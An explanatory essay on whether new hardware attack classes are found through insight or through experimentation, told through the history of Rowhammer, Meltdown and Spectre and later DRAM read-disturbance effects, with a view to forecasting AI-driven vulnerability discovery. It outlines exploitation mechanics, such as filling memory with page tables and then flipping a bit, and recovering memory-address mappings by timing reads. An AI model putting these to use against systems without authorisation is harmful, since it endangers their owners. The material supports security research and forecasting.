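# Is the discovery of new attack classes limited by insight or by experimentation and tooling?

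## What is a new attack class, and how can one tell what held up its discovery?

In computer security, an attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same weakness in the same way. Researchers report thousands of flaws every year, but nearly all belong to known classes. Rowhammer, published in 2014, lets a program change data in memory it has no right to touch, by reading its own memory very many times. Spectre and Meltdown, published in January 2018, let a program learn secrets from work that the processor did ahead of time and then discarded. In both cases, the vulnerable hardware had been on sale for years before the public heard of the problem.

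A new attack class may have gone unnoticed because nobody had put together facts already in print, or because nobody had taken the necessary measurement or built the tool that made it possible. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence. A reasoner much better than any human could quickly find many new classes from what people have already written if ideas are scarce, but it would have to wait for new measurements if those are scarce.

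AI systems already find many individual bugs. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the Firefox 150 release of April 2026 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. Mozilla, the browser's maker, had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found. This is good evidence that AI can find bugs quickly, but it doesn't show whether AI would also be quick to discover a kind of attack that nobody has yet described.

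### Technical background

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor with a transistor for a switch. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, the paper by Kim, Daly and colleagues that introduced Rowhammer, explains that these cells form a grid and that the chip has to open a whole row to read any cell in it. To open a row, the chip raises the voltage on a wire along it, and the charge flows into a buffer that reads it and writes it back. Capacitors leak, so the memory controller refreshes every row, by opening it, once every 64 milliseconds. Opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds, so a row can open more than a million times between two refreshes of its neighbours. Each opening disturbs the neighbours slightly, and after enough openings some nearby cells lose their charge before they are refreshed. Engineers call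 this effect, in which accessing one row alters bits in another, read disturbance.

Main memory is slow, so processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast stores called caches. *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017) gives around 5 clock cycles for a read from the nearest cache and around 200 for a read from main memory. Software can measure the difference. In a technique called Flush+Reload, an attacker who shares a piece of memory with a victim removes it from the cache, waits, and reads it again. A fast read means the victim has used that memory in the meantime. If the victim's choice of what to read depends on a secret key, the attacker has learnt something about the key without reading the key directly.

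Cache timing is a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals secret data. Power consumption is another, and for a long time attackers needed physical access to the device to measure it. According to MITRE's *CWE-1256*, a catalogue entry on hardware features that software can reach, modern processors often contain power meters, so a program can collect the readings if nothing restricts access to them. Researchers use the term "covert channel" when the attacker controls both the sending and the receiving end.

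Processors also work ahead by predicting which path a program will take at a branch and continuing along it, which is called speculative execution, and by running instructions out of order when their inputs are ready. If the prediction proves wrong, or an earlier instruction turns out to be forbidden, the processor discards the results. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) call this discarded work transient execution in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*. The processor undoes changes to the state that a programmer can see directly, such as registers and the contents of memory, but not changes to the caches. If a discarded instruction fetched data from an address that depended on a secret, the data stays in the cache, and timing can reveal the address. Spectre attacks start from a wrong prediction, and Meltdown attacks start from a forbidden instruction.

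Fuzzing means testing a system automatically with many generated inputs. Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trace it to 1990, when testers fed random input to UNIX utilities. They credit Google's OSS-Fuzz service with helping to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 open-source projects. Every fuzzer needs an oracle, which is a rule for detecting failures. For ordinary software, a crash is often enough. Hardware bugs rarely crash a simulated chip, so someone has to specify in advance what counts as a failure, and any bug those checks don't cover goes undetected.

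### Classes, variants and single bugs

Java4Shell is a single bug in the part of Java that decodes base64, a way of writing binary data as plain text. The security firm Calif announced in November 2026 that it had found the bug using an OpenAI model. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that finding the bug took one hour, developing an exploit took two, and the AI usage cost less than $200. The bug had far-reaching consequences because Java is so widely used, but it is a memory error, one of the oldest kinds of software flaw.

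A variant is a new member of a known class. The original Spectre attacks misled the parts of the processor that predict whether a branch will happen and where it will lead. Spectre-RSB applies the same principle to a different part, the one that predicts where a program will continue when a subroutine ends.

The line between a variant and a new class is open to dispute. Transient execution attacks, for example, could be counted as one class or two. Canella and colleagues describe five steps that all of these attacks follow, but they also hold that Spectre and Meltdown exploit fundamentally different properties of the processor and need separate defences. They don't count NetSpectre and SGXSpectre even as variants, because each only applies a known attack in a new setting, and they blame a confusing naming scheme for at least one arguably wrong classification. The earliest attacks in a family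 also don't define its limits. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) argues that far too many hardware engineers study only the first few Spectre variants, although later work found many more ways to trigger speculation.

Memory attacks raise the same difficulty. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) treats Rowhammer and RowPress as two forms of read disturbance. Rowhammer opens a row repeatedly, while RowPress keeps it open for a long time. One could call RowPress a variant of Rowhammer because it causes the same kind of damage, or a new class because its trigger is different.

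MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of weaknesses, uses yet another classification. Its *CWE Mapping Guidance* sets out four levels of abstraction, called pillar, class, base and variant, and its "class" is much broader than an attack class as meant here. Transient execution has its own entry, *CWE-1420*, but only at the "base" level, with three narrower entries beneath it. Rowhammer shares an entry with attacks that tamper with a chip's voltage or read its power meter.

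The choice affects the answer because splitting classes finely gives many more discoveries, most of them made by people who already knew where to look or by programs already directed there. The broader grouping seems better for a question about discovery. It counts transient execution as one class with two branches, because anyone who had understood the common pattern had a list of places to search.

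### Idea, observation, instrument

Historians of science know a version of this problem. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, contrasts the revolutions that Thomas Kuhn described, which begin with ideas, with those of Peter Galison, which begin with experimental tools. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that tools drove science at least as much as ideas did. Jogalekar adds that discoveries about complex systems tend to depend more on tools, because theory can predict less about those systems in advance. Modern chips are complex, and much about them is secret. Kim and colleagues had to work out for themselves part of how Intel processors assign addresses to memory banks, because Intel does not disclose it. But unlike proteins, chips are designed by people, and someone has the design documents.

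Most discoveries of attack classes need an idea, an observation and an instrument. Meltdown needed the suspicion that work a processor discards leaves readable traces, the observation that a real processor passed forbidden data on to the next instruction, and a way to tell a fast memory read from a slow one. To find out what held up a discovery, we can ask which of the three was scarce, meaning that the discovery would have come sooner if that one had been available some years earlier and everything else had stayed the same. This is more useful than asking which one was responsible, since all three were needed.

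A discovery was insight-limited if the facts and tools already existed and only the idea connecting them was missing. It was experiment-limited if nobody could have made the discovery, or convinced others of it, until somebody had measured something. Tooling, the instruments and software that make measurements possible, easy or automatic, can turn an experiment-limited discovery into an insight-limited one, because once a measurement takes almost no effort, only the idea of making it is missing.

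Measurements also differ greatly in the equipment they require. Fogh tested a theory about Intel processors with a thousand runs on an ordinary laptop chip. Kim and colleagues gathered 129 memory modules and tested them on eight programmable circuit boards inside a heat chamber. Both discoveries could be experiment-limited in the strict sense, but a program with access to a laptop can do the first kind of experiment unaided.

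### Five tests, and how far to trust them

Discovery lag is the time between when all the ingredients of an attack became available and when someone discovered it. A long lag that ends without a new measurement suggests that an idea was missing. In *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, Schneier (2018) is not surprised that designers had built insecure processors for 20 years, but is surprised that it took that long to discover. The length of a lag, however, depends on which ingredient counts as the last. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Fogh (2018) dates the foundations of Meltdown to research on cache side channels around 2005, then lists papers from 2013 and 2016 on how much work a processor does when a program requests the operating system's private memory. In his view, the bug was "surrounded on all sides" by the end of 2016. Measured from then, the lag is less than a year instead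 of two decades.

A long lag may also mean that nobody was looking. Schneier says that the people with the right expertise were too busy with ordinary software bugs. Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers of Spectre, similarly said of the chip industry that "The processor people were looking at performance and not looking at security" (Taipei Times, 2018). Neglect differs from both a missing idea and a missing measurement, but for the forecast it is closer to a missing idea, since a tireless reasoner would have attention to spare for neglected areas.

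When a correct idea fails in an experiment, this suggests, by contrast, that measurement held up the discovery. In July 2017 Fogh argued that an Intel processor might carry on after a forbidden read and leave a trace of the forbidden data in the cache. His first measurements supported part of this. Reading a test address took about 71 cycles on average when a discarded instruction had touched it and about 286 when none had. But the forbidden value seemed to come back as zero, and he published a negative result. His theory was right about processors of this kind, but argument alone could not have shown that.

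Such a case is hard to interpret, because an experiment can fail through bad design as well as lack of equipment. Fogh later attributed the failure to having simplified the test as far as he could. Published near misses are also a poor sample, because hardly anyone remembers the wrong ideas that failed in the same way. The surviving cases therefore make good guesses look more common than they were.

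Sometimes an observation was made before anyone recognised what it meant. Kim and colleagues write that memory makers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells can disturb one another, but treated this as a reliability problem. Hackaday (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s that warned against fetching data into a cache across privilege boundaries, the barriers that keep ordinary programs out of protected memory. These examples suggest that insight was lacking, though hindsight makes it easy to see similarities between early observations and later attacks. Kim and colleagues found that every module they tested from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable, and inferred that disturbance errors in memory on sale were fairly recent. An engineer who contained a milder form of the effect in an older chip may therefore have been right to treat it as a reliability problem.

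A specific prediction made before the measurement is the best evidence that reasoning could have been enough. In January 2018, Schneier correctly predicted that more attacks would follow the first two, but he named no mechanism. Canella and colleagues arranged the known attacks in a tree, looked for gaps, and tested them. They found six new attacks, all variants of known ones, while other branches of the tree gave negative results. Reasoning told them where to look, but they needed experiments to learn which branches led to working attacks.

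Even a specific prediction about memory chips is hard to check. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) reports that measurements on real chips do not always match the effects seen in device simulations, because the chips' internal layout is not visible from outside. Measurements can therefore appear to refute a sound prediction or match an unsound one by luck.

The remaining evidence is the discoverers' own accounts of what prompted them. Jann Horn, the Google researcher who found the flaws first, had been reading Intel's manuals and was not looking for a major vulnerability, according to Fortune (2018). Daniel Gruss, whose team in Graz found them later, told the magazine that the other teams had clues to start from, while Horn worked from scratch. Intel received four reports within months. Fogh explains the cluster by saying that the bug was "ripe" after years of accumulated research,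 which suggests that the earlier measurements mattered a great deal. Kocher, in a passage from Wired that Gruber (2018) reproduces, calls it "a crazy coincidence" and sees no reason why somebody could not have found the attack years earlier.

Fogh says that his explanation is speculation. People who have made a discovery tend to remember the process as more direct than it was, and reporters seldom interview those who tried something similar and found nothing. Documents written before anyone knew the outcome, such as Fogh's post of July 2017, deserve more weight than interviews from the following January.

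## How was Rowhammer found?

Rowhammer took two steps to discover, and different obstacles delayed each one. Engineers first found that heavy use of one memory row corrupts the rows beside it. Almost three years later, other people showed that an attacker could use this to take over a computer.

### What the industry knew by 2012

According to Kim and colleagues, memory makers had long guarded against disturbance by designing circuits that isolated the cells better and by testing finished chips to weed out the bad ones. One published production test, already called "hammer", writes to each cell a thousand times and checks whether nearby cells have changed. The most fragile module Kim and colleagues examined closely needed 139,000 activations of a row before a bit flipped, so a test that short would almost certainly have passed it.

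By the middle of 2012, engineers at Intel knew that these precautions were failing. *Row hammer refresh command* (Bains, Halbert and colleagues, 2016), a patent Intel applied for on 30 June 2012, describes computers with DDR3 memory, then the standard type, that failed intermittently under heavy workloads. Researchers had traced the failures to repeated access to a single row. In chips made with a 32-nanometre process, 550,000 accesses between two refreshes were very likely to corrupt the adjacent row. The industry already called the fault "row hammer" or "1 row disturb". Bains and his co-inventors proposed that the memory controller order an extra refresh of the neighbouring rows whenever a program accessed a row too often.

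Ordinary software could trigger the fault by accident. *Architectural Support for Mitigating Row Hammering in DRAM Memories* (Kim, Nair and Qureshi, 2014) reports simulations of standard benchmark programs, one of which opened a single row 400,000 times between refreshes. The industry therefore didn't need a theory of Rowhammer to come across it, because computers failed and engineers looked for the cause. Intel's patent application was not published until 2 January 2014.

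### The Carnegie Mellon study

Onur Mutlu's group at Carnegie Mellon University came across Rowhammer while studying how memory fails as its cells shrink. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) writes of "our stumbling on the RowHammer problem". The group had built a platform for testing DRAM chips in 2011 and 2012. Its original purpose, according to Mutlu and Kim (2019) in *RowHammer*, was to measure how long cells hold their charge. The group was also testing flash memory, which is used in solid-state drives. They knew that reading flash disturbs nearby cells and wanted to know how common the effect was in DRAM.

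Mutlu and three students spent the summer of 2012 at Intel, where they finished calibrating the platform. They began testing for Rowhammer that summer. Mutlu acknowledges that the industry already knew about the problem, but doesn't say whether the group first heard of it from Intel, where two of the paper's authors worked.

Kim and colleagues published the results in June 2014. They found errors in 110 of 129 modules, with rates between 83 and 88 per cent for each of three manufacturers. The oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010. For each manufacturer, every module made before a certain date was free of errors, and nearly every module made after it had them. These dates coincided with new versions of the chips, so changes in manufacturing had probably introduced the fault.

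The group could also trace the errors to the opening and closing of rows. Repeatedly opening, reading and closing a row flipped bits in its neighbours, but opening it once and reading it many times before closing it did not. The leakiest cells did not tend to flip first. In each of three modules, Rowhammer could flip at most 700 of roughly a million of the leakiest cells. Raising the temperature from 50 to 70 °C changed the number of errors by at most about 10 per cent, even though heat makes cells leak much faster.

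The group could only offer hypotheses about the physical cause, because it could not analyse the chips at device level. Mutlu and Kim report that at least two major manufacturers later confirmed the hypotheses as possible causes.

Kim and colleagues wrote a short program to show that the fault mattered outside the laboratory. Using only unprivileged instructions, it reads alternately from two rows and clears the data from the cache each time, so that its reads reach the memory chip. Over two runs with one vulnerable module, it flipped between about 16,000 and 23,000 bits on each of three generations of Intel processor, and 59 on an AMD processor. A control version that read from only one address flipped none. They ran the program inside a modified memory tester that bypassed normal address translation, so this was not yet an attack on a working system.

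Some other specialists did not see the work's importance. In May 2013 the group submitted its paper to the MICRO conference, which rejected it. The group then tested more chips and strengthened its proposed defences, and the ISCA conference accepted the paper for 2014. Two of the six ISCA reviewers still voted against it. Mutlu says their reasons were "interesting" but does not give them.

### What the test platform made possible

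The platform used FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The group configured them as memory controllers that it could direct cycle by cycle, which a normal computer doesn't allow. Olgun, Hassan and colleagues (2022) explain in *DRAM Bender* that a program can only ask to load or store data, and that the computer's memory controller turns these requests into commands that always obey the memory standard's timing rules. Software also can't decide when the memory refreshes. Cojocar, Loughlin and colleagues (2021), in *mFIT*, consider control over refreshes essential for measuring Rowhammer precisely. The controllers in the machines that ran the short program also scrambled data on its way to the chips, so the group could not know exactly what the cells held.

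Industrial memory testers also offer close control, but Cojocar and colleagues report prices starting at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hassan, Vijaykumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *SoftMC* that these machines are also a poor choice for investigating new kinds of failure, because manufacturers optimise them for testing as many chips as possible, generally with a fixed pattern.

FPGA boards were far cheaper. The group later ran SoftMC, an open-source successor to its platform, on Xilinx's ML605 kit, which was priced at $1,995. At that price, the eight boards in the 2014 study would have cost about $16,000. The other expenses were the memory modules, two host computers, the heat chamber and, probably the largest, the time spent assembling the setup. Testing has since become even easier. Cojocar and colleagues built a $61 device that sits between an ordinary server and its memory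 and blocks refreshes, and a Rowhammer experiment takes 12 lines of code on Olgun and colleagues' platform.

It is less clear that anyone needed an FPGA to notice the effect. The short program flipped bits on ordinary processors. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) tested 29 laptops and saw flips on 15, including models from 2010 and 2011. They didn't need to know how each processor arranges its memory. Somebody who had an affected laptop and suspected the effect could probably have seen Rowhammer several years before the paper came out.

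But a few flipped bits on a laptop look like a faulty memory module. To rule that out, someone had to show that repeatedly opening rows caused the flips and that most of the recent chips from all three manufacturers had the fault. The platform made this much easier, and the group probably could not have convinced sceptical reviewers without it. In this sense the physical discovery was limited by experimentation, even though the simplest version of the experiment needed no special equipment.

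### From a reliability fault to a security hole

Kim and colleagues recognized that the flips were a security problem. Keeping programs apart depends on reads changing nothing in memory and writes changing only the address written to. Rowhammer violates both conditions. They believed that with some engineering effort they could turn their program into an attack that corrupts other programs, crashes the machine or perhaps takes control of it. They left that for future work because their aim was to understand and prevent the errors.

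Kim, Nair and Qureshi at Georgia Tech drew a similar conclusion at almost the same time. They submitted their paper in April 2014, and in the published version they warn that a malicious program, easily written in a few lines, could deliberately destroy another program's data, which they call a security issue. They received a preprint of the Carnegie Mellon paper on 2 May and revised their own later that month, so the warning may not have been in the original version, and they may not have reached the conclusion independently.

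Most people were not persuaded and continued to treat Rowhammer as a reliability issue, according to the abstract of the 2015 Black Hat talk *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*. They apparently thought the bit flips were too random for an attacker to rely on.

Seaborn and Dullien proved them wrong in March 2015, in a post on the blog of Project Zero, Google's security research team. They had learnt of the fault from the 2014 paper and took up the task it had left open. Their main attack targets page tables, the records that determine which parts of physical memory a program can reach. A colleague, Matthew Dempsky, had suggested this target. The attacking program makes the operating system fill most of the memory with the program's page tables, then uses Rowhammer to flip a bit in one of them. The altered entry is likely to point to another of the program's own page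 tables. The program can then rewrite that table to give itself access to the whole memory.

Their other attack broke out of Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted code safely. Native Client checks a program's instructions before running them, but a bit flip can make a safe instruction unsafe after the check. It was the first target because Seaborn worked on Native Client and had written escapes from it.

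The general idea behind both attacks was not new. In 2003 Govindavajhala and Appel had described how to use random memory errors to escape from a Java virtual machine, and Seaborn and Dullien write that many security researchers knew that bit flips could be exploitable. Attackers had lacked a way to cause the flips from software. Rowhammer provided one, and its flips were far from random. In the three modules that Kim and colleagues tested ten times, between 73 and 78 per cent of the affected cells flipped every time. An attacker could therefore look for a cell that flipped in a useful way and then use it. The 2014 paper had thus already greatly weakened the main reason for doubting that anyone could exploit Rowhammer.

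The clearest insight in Rowhammer's history was to target page tables and fill memory with them, so that a bit flip would probably land somewhere useful to an attacker. This required knowing how operating systems manage memory and taking a hardware paper seriously, but no new facts about memory chips. The attack was working within nine months of the paper's publication.

### What held the discovery up

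The physical effect was discovered soon after it appeared. The oldest vulnerable module in the 2014 study was from 2010, and Intel's engineers had a diagnosis by June 2012. The last condition needed for the attack was a change in the chips themselves. Most of the older modules in the study showed no errors, so even a very good reasoner examining them in 2008 would have found nothing to exploit.

The security step took longer than it had to. Intel had made the observation by 2012, nine years after the idea of exploiting bit flips appeared in print. A security specialist who read the patent application on the day Intel filed it could have suggested an attack, so this step seems to have been limited by insight for people inside the industry. However, someone there may have thought of an attack, and a company that recognised a security hole in memory already on sale would have had good reason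 to leave it out of a patent.

The 2014 warning that a system could be hijacked counts as a successful prediction, since it described the mechanism and the consequence before anyone had built the attack. A numerical prediction by Kim, Nair and Qureshi at Georgia Tech is less impressive than its accuracy suggests. They calculated that about 130,000 activations should be enough to flip a bit, which is close to the measured 139,000. But they assumed that hammering increases leakage 11-fold, near the top of their stated range of 4 to 11.7, and with a 4-fold increase their formula gives about 430,000. They also already knew that the effect existed.

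Fogh predicted Meltdown, tested for it and wrongly gave up. Nobody is known to have done the same with Rowhammer, but other work on DRAM shows how it could happen. Hassan and colleagues tested two published proposals for reading freshly charged cells faster. They considered the reasoning behind the proposals sound, but could not observe the expected gain on 24 real chips at normal refresh intervals. They believe each chip waits a fixed time before sensing the charge, and that nothing outside the chip can shorten the wait.

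Mutlu's group tested for Rowhammer deliberately. It knew about read disturbance in flash and knew that the industry had seen something similar in DRAM. Mutlu's word "stumbling", which he used nine years after the paper appeared, suggests an accident. His account has some support, because the group had the right instrument for an unrelated reason and had used it in a study of charge retention published in 2013.

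One objection is that if Intel and the memory makers already had the measurement, outsiders were waiting for disclosure rather than an experiment. A good deal of evidence supports this. *The Known Failure Mechanism in DDR3 memory called "Row Hammer"*, an undated industry paper by Aichinger, reports that the fault had appeared in some data centres, that IBM had changed its firmware to deal with it, and that Samsung was promoting its next generation of memory to investors as a solution. The minutes of JEDEC, the memory standards body, did not mention it. Aichinger, whose company sells equipment for detecting Rowhammer, concludes that the problem was real but "clearly not well known".

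Seaborn and Dullien also found signs that manufacturers were addressing Rowhammer without publicizing it. A new JEDEC standard for low-power memory contained protections against Rowhammer without using the name. On one laptop, bits flipped in under five minutes. After they updated its firmware, flips took almost 40 minutes, and they suspected that the manufacturer had raised the refresh rate. They argue that more public discussion might have exposed the security problem sooner.

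The objection is largely right about the years from 2012 to 2014, although Mutlu maintains that no comprehensive analysis existed before the group's own. But the industry still learnt of the physical effect from failing computers rather than by reasoning. Secrecy kept the measurement from the people most likely to see its use in an attack. Someone with only public documents would have had very little to reason from before Intel's application came out in January 2014. Someone with access to Intel's failure reports could have proposed the attack about eighteen months earlier.

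## Could Rowhammer have been predicted from physics?

Almost nothing had been published about Rowhammer before 2014, but the physics of transistors was well known. A DRAM cell is only a capacitor and a transistor, and engineers have software that simulates both. If any hardware attack could be predicted by reasoning instead of measurement, Rowhammer should be one.

Several groups have since tried to reproduce Rowhammer in such simulations. They already knew the effect existed, so their results are a generous estimate of what the same methods could have predicted before it was discovered.

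### How an open row disturbs its neighbours

Each row has a wire, called its wordline, that opens the row by switching on its transistors. In modern chips, cells from adjacent rows sit in pairs, and each pair shares a small island of silicon. On one side of a cell is its partner's wordline, called the neighbouring wordline, which crosses the shared island. On the other side is the passing wordline, which only runs past the end of the island.

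*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (July 2026), which combines chip tests with simulation, describes how opening and closing a neighbouring wordline disturbs a cell. When the wordline opens, tiny defects near it, called charge traps, capture electrons. When the wordline closes, the traps release the electrons, and some migrate into the victim cell. Electrons are negatively charged, so each repetition lowers the cell's voltage slightly, and after enough of them a stored 1 becomes a 0.

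The passing wordline has the opposite effect. When it opens, its electric field pulls electrons out of the victim cell. When it closes, some electrons return, but others drift into the surrounding silicon or towards the bitline, the wire that carries data along a column. The cell's voltage rises, and eventually a stored 0 becomes a 1.

This account predicts the bit flips well when a row is hammered from one side. Each row is the neighbouring wordline for half the cells in the row beside it and the passing wordline for the other half, in alternation. Hammering from one side should therefore flip 1s and 0s in alternating positions, and hammering from the other side should swap those positions. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* reports this pattern on real chips, with a perfect match on every module but one, where the match was 99.7 per cent.

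### Where the simulations went wrong

Hammering the rows on both sides of a victim in alternation takes far fewer activations to flip bits. The best earlier simulation predicted that this would strengthen 1-to-0 flips and eliminate 0-to-1 flips. The passing wordline is open whenever the neighbouring wordline closes and its traps release electrons, and the open wordline's field pulls those electrons towards the victim.

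*Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* tested this on 96 DDR4 chips of 12 types from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three major manufacturers. All of them had bit flips in both directions. On average, the first 0-to-1 flip even took 24.7 per cent fewer activations than the first 1-to-0 flip. The 1-to-0 flips outnumbered the 0-to-1 flips only at about five times as many activations as the first 0-to-1 flip took.

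For RowPress, where a row stays open for a long time, simulations instead predicted flips in both directions, but nearly all the chips produced only 1-to-0 flips. The whole experiment produced a single 0-to-1 flip. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* reports another mismatch. In the older models, the leakage from hammering and the leakage from holding a row open counteract each other, so keeping the row open slightly longer should at first make flips harder to cause. On real chips, it always made them easier.

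The July study modelled a cell with dimensions typical of a recent manufacturing process and calibrated the transistor against a manufacturer's data. It then brought simulation and measurement into agreement by varying the unknown properties.

One factor was the position of the charge traps. With a single trap near the neighbouring wordline, hammering from both sides rather than one cut the activations needed for a 1-to-0 flip by 75.5 per cent and eliminated 0-to-1 flips. With the trap near the passing wordline, the result was almost exactly reversed. A real chip has traps in both places, so it flips both ways. The chip tests support this explanation, because on every module an average of less than 7 per cent of the individual cells that flipped did so in both directions.

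The distances to the two wordlines also mattered. The passing wordline is closer to where the victim cell stores its charge, so electrons have less distance to travel, which would explain why 0-to-1 flips appear first. Electrical coupling between the wordlines would also explain this, and the study doesn't rule out either explanation.

The density of another kind of defect, hole traps deep in the silicon, had the most striking effect. At a low density, holding the passing wordline open for longer reduced the number of activations needed for a 0-to-1 flip, as on real chips, but at a higher density it increased that number. Without knowing the density, no one could have predicted whether the number would rise or fall.

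Simulation alone could not explain the missing RowPress flips either. The researchers measured leakage in specially fabricated transistors and found that the neighbouring wordline would need more than 4 volts to cause the flips, while their model of normal operation uses 2.5 volts.

The researchers did all of this fitting after tests on real chips had already shown the result. To explain why 1-to-0 flips end up more common, they suppose that manufacturing leaves more traps near the neighbouring wordline, but they note that nobody has yet reported a direct comparison. The simulation counts a flip once the cell's voltage has moved by 0.1 volts, a threshold they chose, so it doesn't predict how many activations a particular chip will withstand. They conclude that testing real chips "remains critical".

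### What physics could have given

An attacker can exploit a bit flip whatever its cause, so getting the directions wrong need not have prevented anyone from predicting the attack. The number of activations needed to flip a bit matters more. A row can be opened roughly 1.3 million times between two refreshes. Rowhammer is a security hole if the weakest of a chip's billions of cells flips after 139,000 activations, as in the most fragile module of the 2014 study, but only a curiosity if that cell needs two million.

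That number varies widely even among similar products. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* tested three versions of Samsung's 8-gigabit chip. They needed on average 43,840, 15,398 and 9,684 activations of each aggressor row before a 0 became a 1, a more than fourfold difference.

Someone reasoning from physics could have suspected that neighbouring cells disturb each other, and perhaps roughly how, but could not have worked out the thresholds, the directions of the flips or which chips were affected. That suspicion alone would still have been worth testing on a laptop.

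### Half-Double, RowPress and ColumnDisturb

Three effects discovered after Rowhammer offer another test. By then, researchers in the field knew about read disturbance and had good reason to look for more of it.

Google announced in *Introducing Half-Double* (2021) that hammering can flip bits beyond the adjacent row. An attacker accesses a row two places away from the victim very many times and the row in between only a few times. Google attributed this to the "worsening physics" of some newer chips, and The Hacker News' *Half-Double Rowhammer technique* (2021) quotes the company's researchers calling the effect an intrinsic property of the silicon. One of those researchers was Yoongu Kim, the first author of the 2014 Rowhammer paper. The full paper by Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, *Half-Double* (2022), reports an attack on up-to-date Chromebooks that took less than 45 minutes on average.

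The idea behind Half-Double was simple. Electrical coupling weakens with distance but extends beyond the next row. Yet Kogler and colleagues point out that defences against Rowhammer assumed that the aggressor and victim rows were adjacent. Anyone could have questioned that assumption by reasoning alone, but it took experiments to find out whether the weaker coupling could flip bits in commercial chips.

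In *RowPress*, Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when a row stays open. They tested 164 DDR4 chips on an FPGA platform, keeping rows open for times ranging from 36 nanoseconds, about the minimum, to 30 milliseconds. For each setting they looked for the fewest activations that flipped a bit. They switched off refreshes, which also disabled any defences inside the chips, and kept each test shorter than the normal refresh period so that ordinary leakage would not affect the results.

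At 80 °C, keeping the row open for 7.8 microseconds reduced the number of activations needed to flip a bit by a factor of 17.6 on average, compared with the most effective form of hammering. At 70.2 microseconds, the longest the memory standard allows, the factor was 159.4. At 30 milliseconds, a single activation was sometimes enough. Fewer than 0.013 per cent of the cells vulnerable to RowPress were also vulnerable to Rowhammer. Heat made RowPress much worse, although it had hardly affected Rowhammer in tests in 2014. On a computer whose memory had protection against Rowhammer, an ordinary program caused bit flips using RowPress when conventional hammering failed.

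A theorist who treated RowPress as a stronger form of Rowhammer would have been wrong about which cells fail and how temperature affects them. According to *ColumnKeeper* (2026), every row in newer chips is vulnerable to RowPress, compared with about 60 per cent of rows in older chips from the same manufacturer.

ColumnDisturb spreads along columns instead of rows. Opening a row drives a voltage onto its bitlines, and each bitline connects to cells in many other rows. The 2025 paper *ColumnDisturb* tested 216 DDR4 chips and four chips of high-bandwidth memory, a stacked type of DRAM. Hammering one row or holding it open could disturb cells in as many as 3,072 rows. Every DDR4 chip had at least one vulnerable cell.

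Most of the work went into ruling out other causes. The team switched off refreshes, sometimes for half a second or more, which is long enough for some cells to lose their charge without any disturbance. It tested repeatedly for such cells and excluded them. It also ignored the eight rows closest to the aggressor, where Rowhammer or RowPress might have caused the flips. In one Micron module, at least four cells between 374 and 446 rows from the aggressor flipped within 63.6 milliseconds, just inside the normal refresh period. Without disturbance, cells in that module held their data for at least 512 milliseconds.

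The team offers only a hypothesis about the cause, which is that a low voltage on the bitline may draw charge out of the cell, either through its transistor or through the insulation between the capacitor and the bitline. Experiments support this hypothesis. Lowering the average bitline voltage from its maximum to zero multiplied the number of vulnerable cells by 1.65 in SK Hynix chips, 7.5 in Samsung chips and 26.31 in Micron chips, a spread that no one would have predicted from a physical argument.

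Of the three, ColumnDisturb looks the most like a missed prediction. Earlier work on chip manufacturing had noted that shrinking cells brings the capacitor's contact closer to the bitline, creating a possible leakage path between them. The FPGA platform had been in use since 2019. A reader who connected the two could have proposed the experiment some years earlier, but could not have predicted its result.

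### What nobody publishes

Arbitrary design choices can't be predicted from physics. To hammer efficiently, an attacker has to know which addresses lie in adjacent rows of the same bank (a section of the chip with its own row buffer). The processor's memory controller uses a formula to map addresses to banks and rows. Zhang and Harris (2026) describe these formulas as "typically undocumented and vendor-specific" in *Verified DRAM Address Mapping Reverse Engineering with Threshold Sweep*.

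Researchers recover them by timing memory reads. A bank can have only one row open at a time, so reading alternately from two rows in the same bank is slow, because each read has to close the row the other needs. Reads from different banks do not interfere. Zhang and Harris collected 10 million such timings and used the slow pairs to work out the formula.

They assume that each bit of the bank's number is the parity of certain address bits, meaning that it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Let m mark the address bits that take part. If addresses a and b are in the same bank, their parities must agree, which gives the equation

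m · (a ⊕ b) = 0 (mod 2),

where a ⊕ b marks the positions in which the two addresses differ. Every slow pair supplies one equation, and ordinary linear algebra then finds the possible values of m. The method produced seven parity rules for a Jetson Orin Nano board and four for a Raspberry Pi 4B.

To check the Jetson result, they used the rules to predict which pairs would be slow, and about 99.7 per cent of the trials matched the predictions. When they left out any one rule, the figure fell to about half. This is expected if every rule is real, because without it two banks look like one and half of the pairs predicted to be slow are fast. An AI system could carry out the whole procedure by itself, since it requires only a program running on the board.

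Memory makers also renumber the rows inside their chips. Researchers use Rowhammer itself to find a row's true neighbours, by hammering the row and seeing which others lose bits. The ColumnDisturb team found the boundaries between blocks of rows by trying to copy data directly from one row to another inside the chip, which works only within a block. *Enabling Efficient and Scalable DRAM Read Disturbance Mitigation via New Experimental Insights* (2024) mentions work that used an electron microscope and an ion beam to study how the cells are arranged.

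Such inferences can be wrong. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* acknowledges that the usual method for finding out whether a cell stores a 1 as a high or a low voltage may not fully work on modern chips. If it doesn't, misidentified cells would account for part of the conflict with the simulations. This is less likely because the July 2026 study found a close match for hammering from one side.

### How much vulnerability varies

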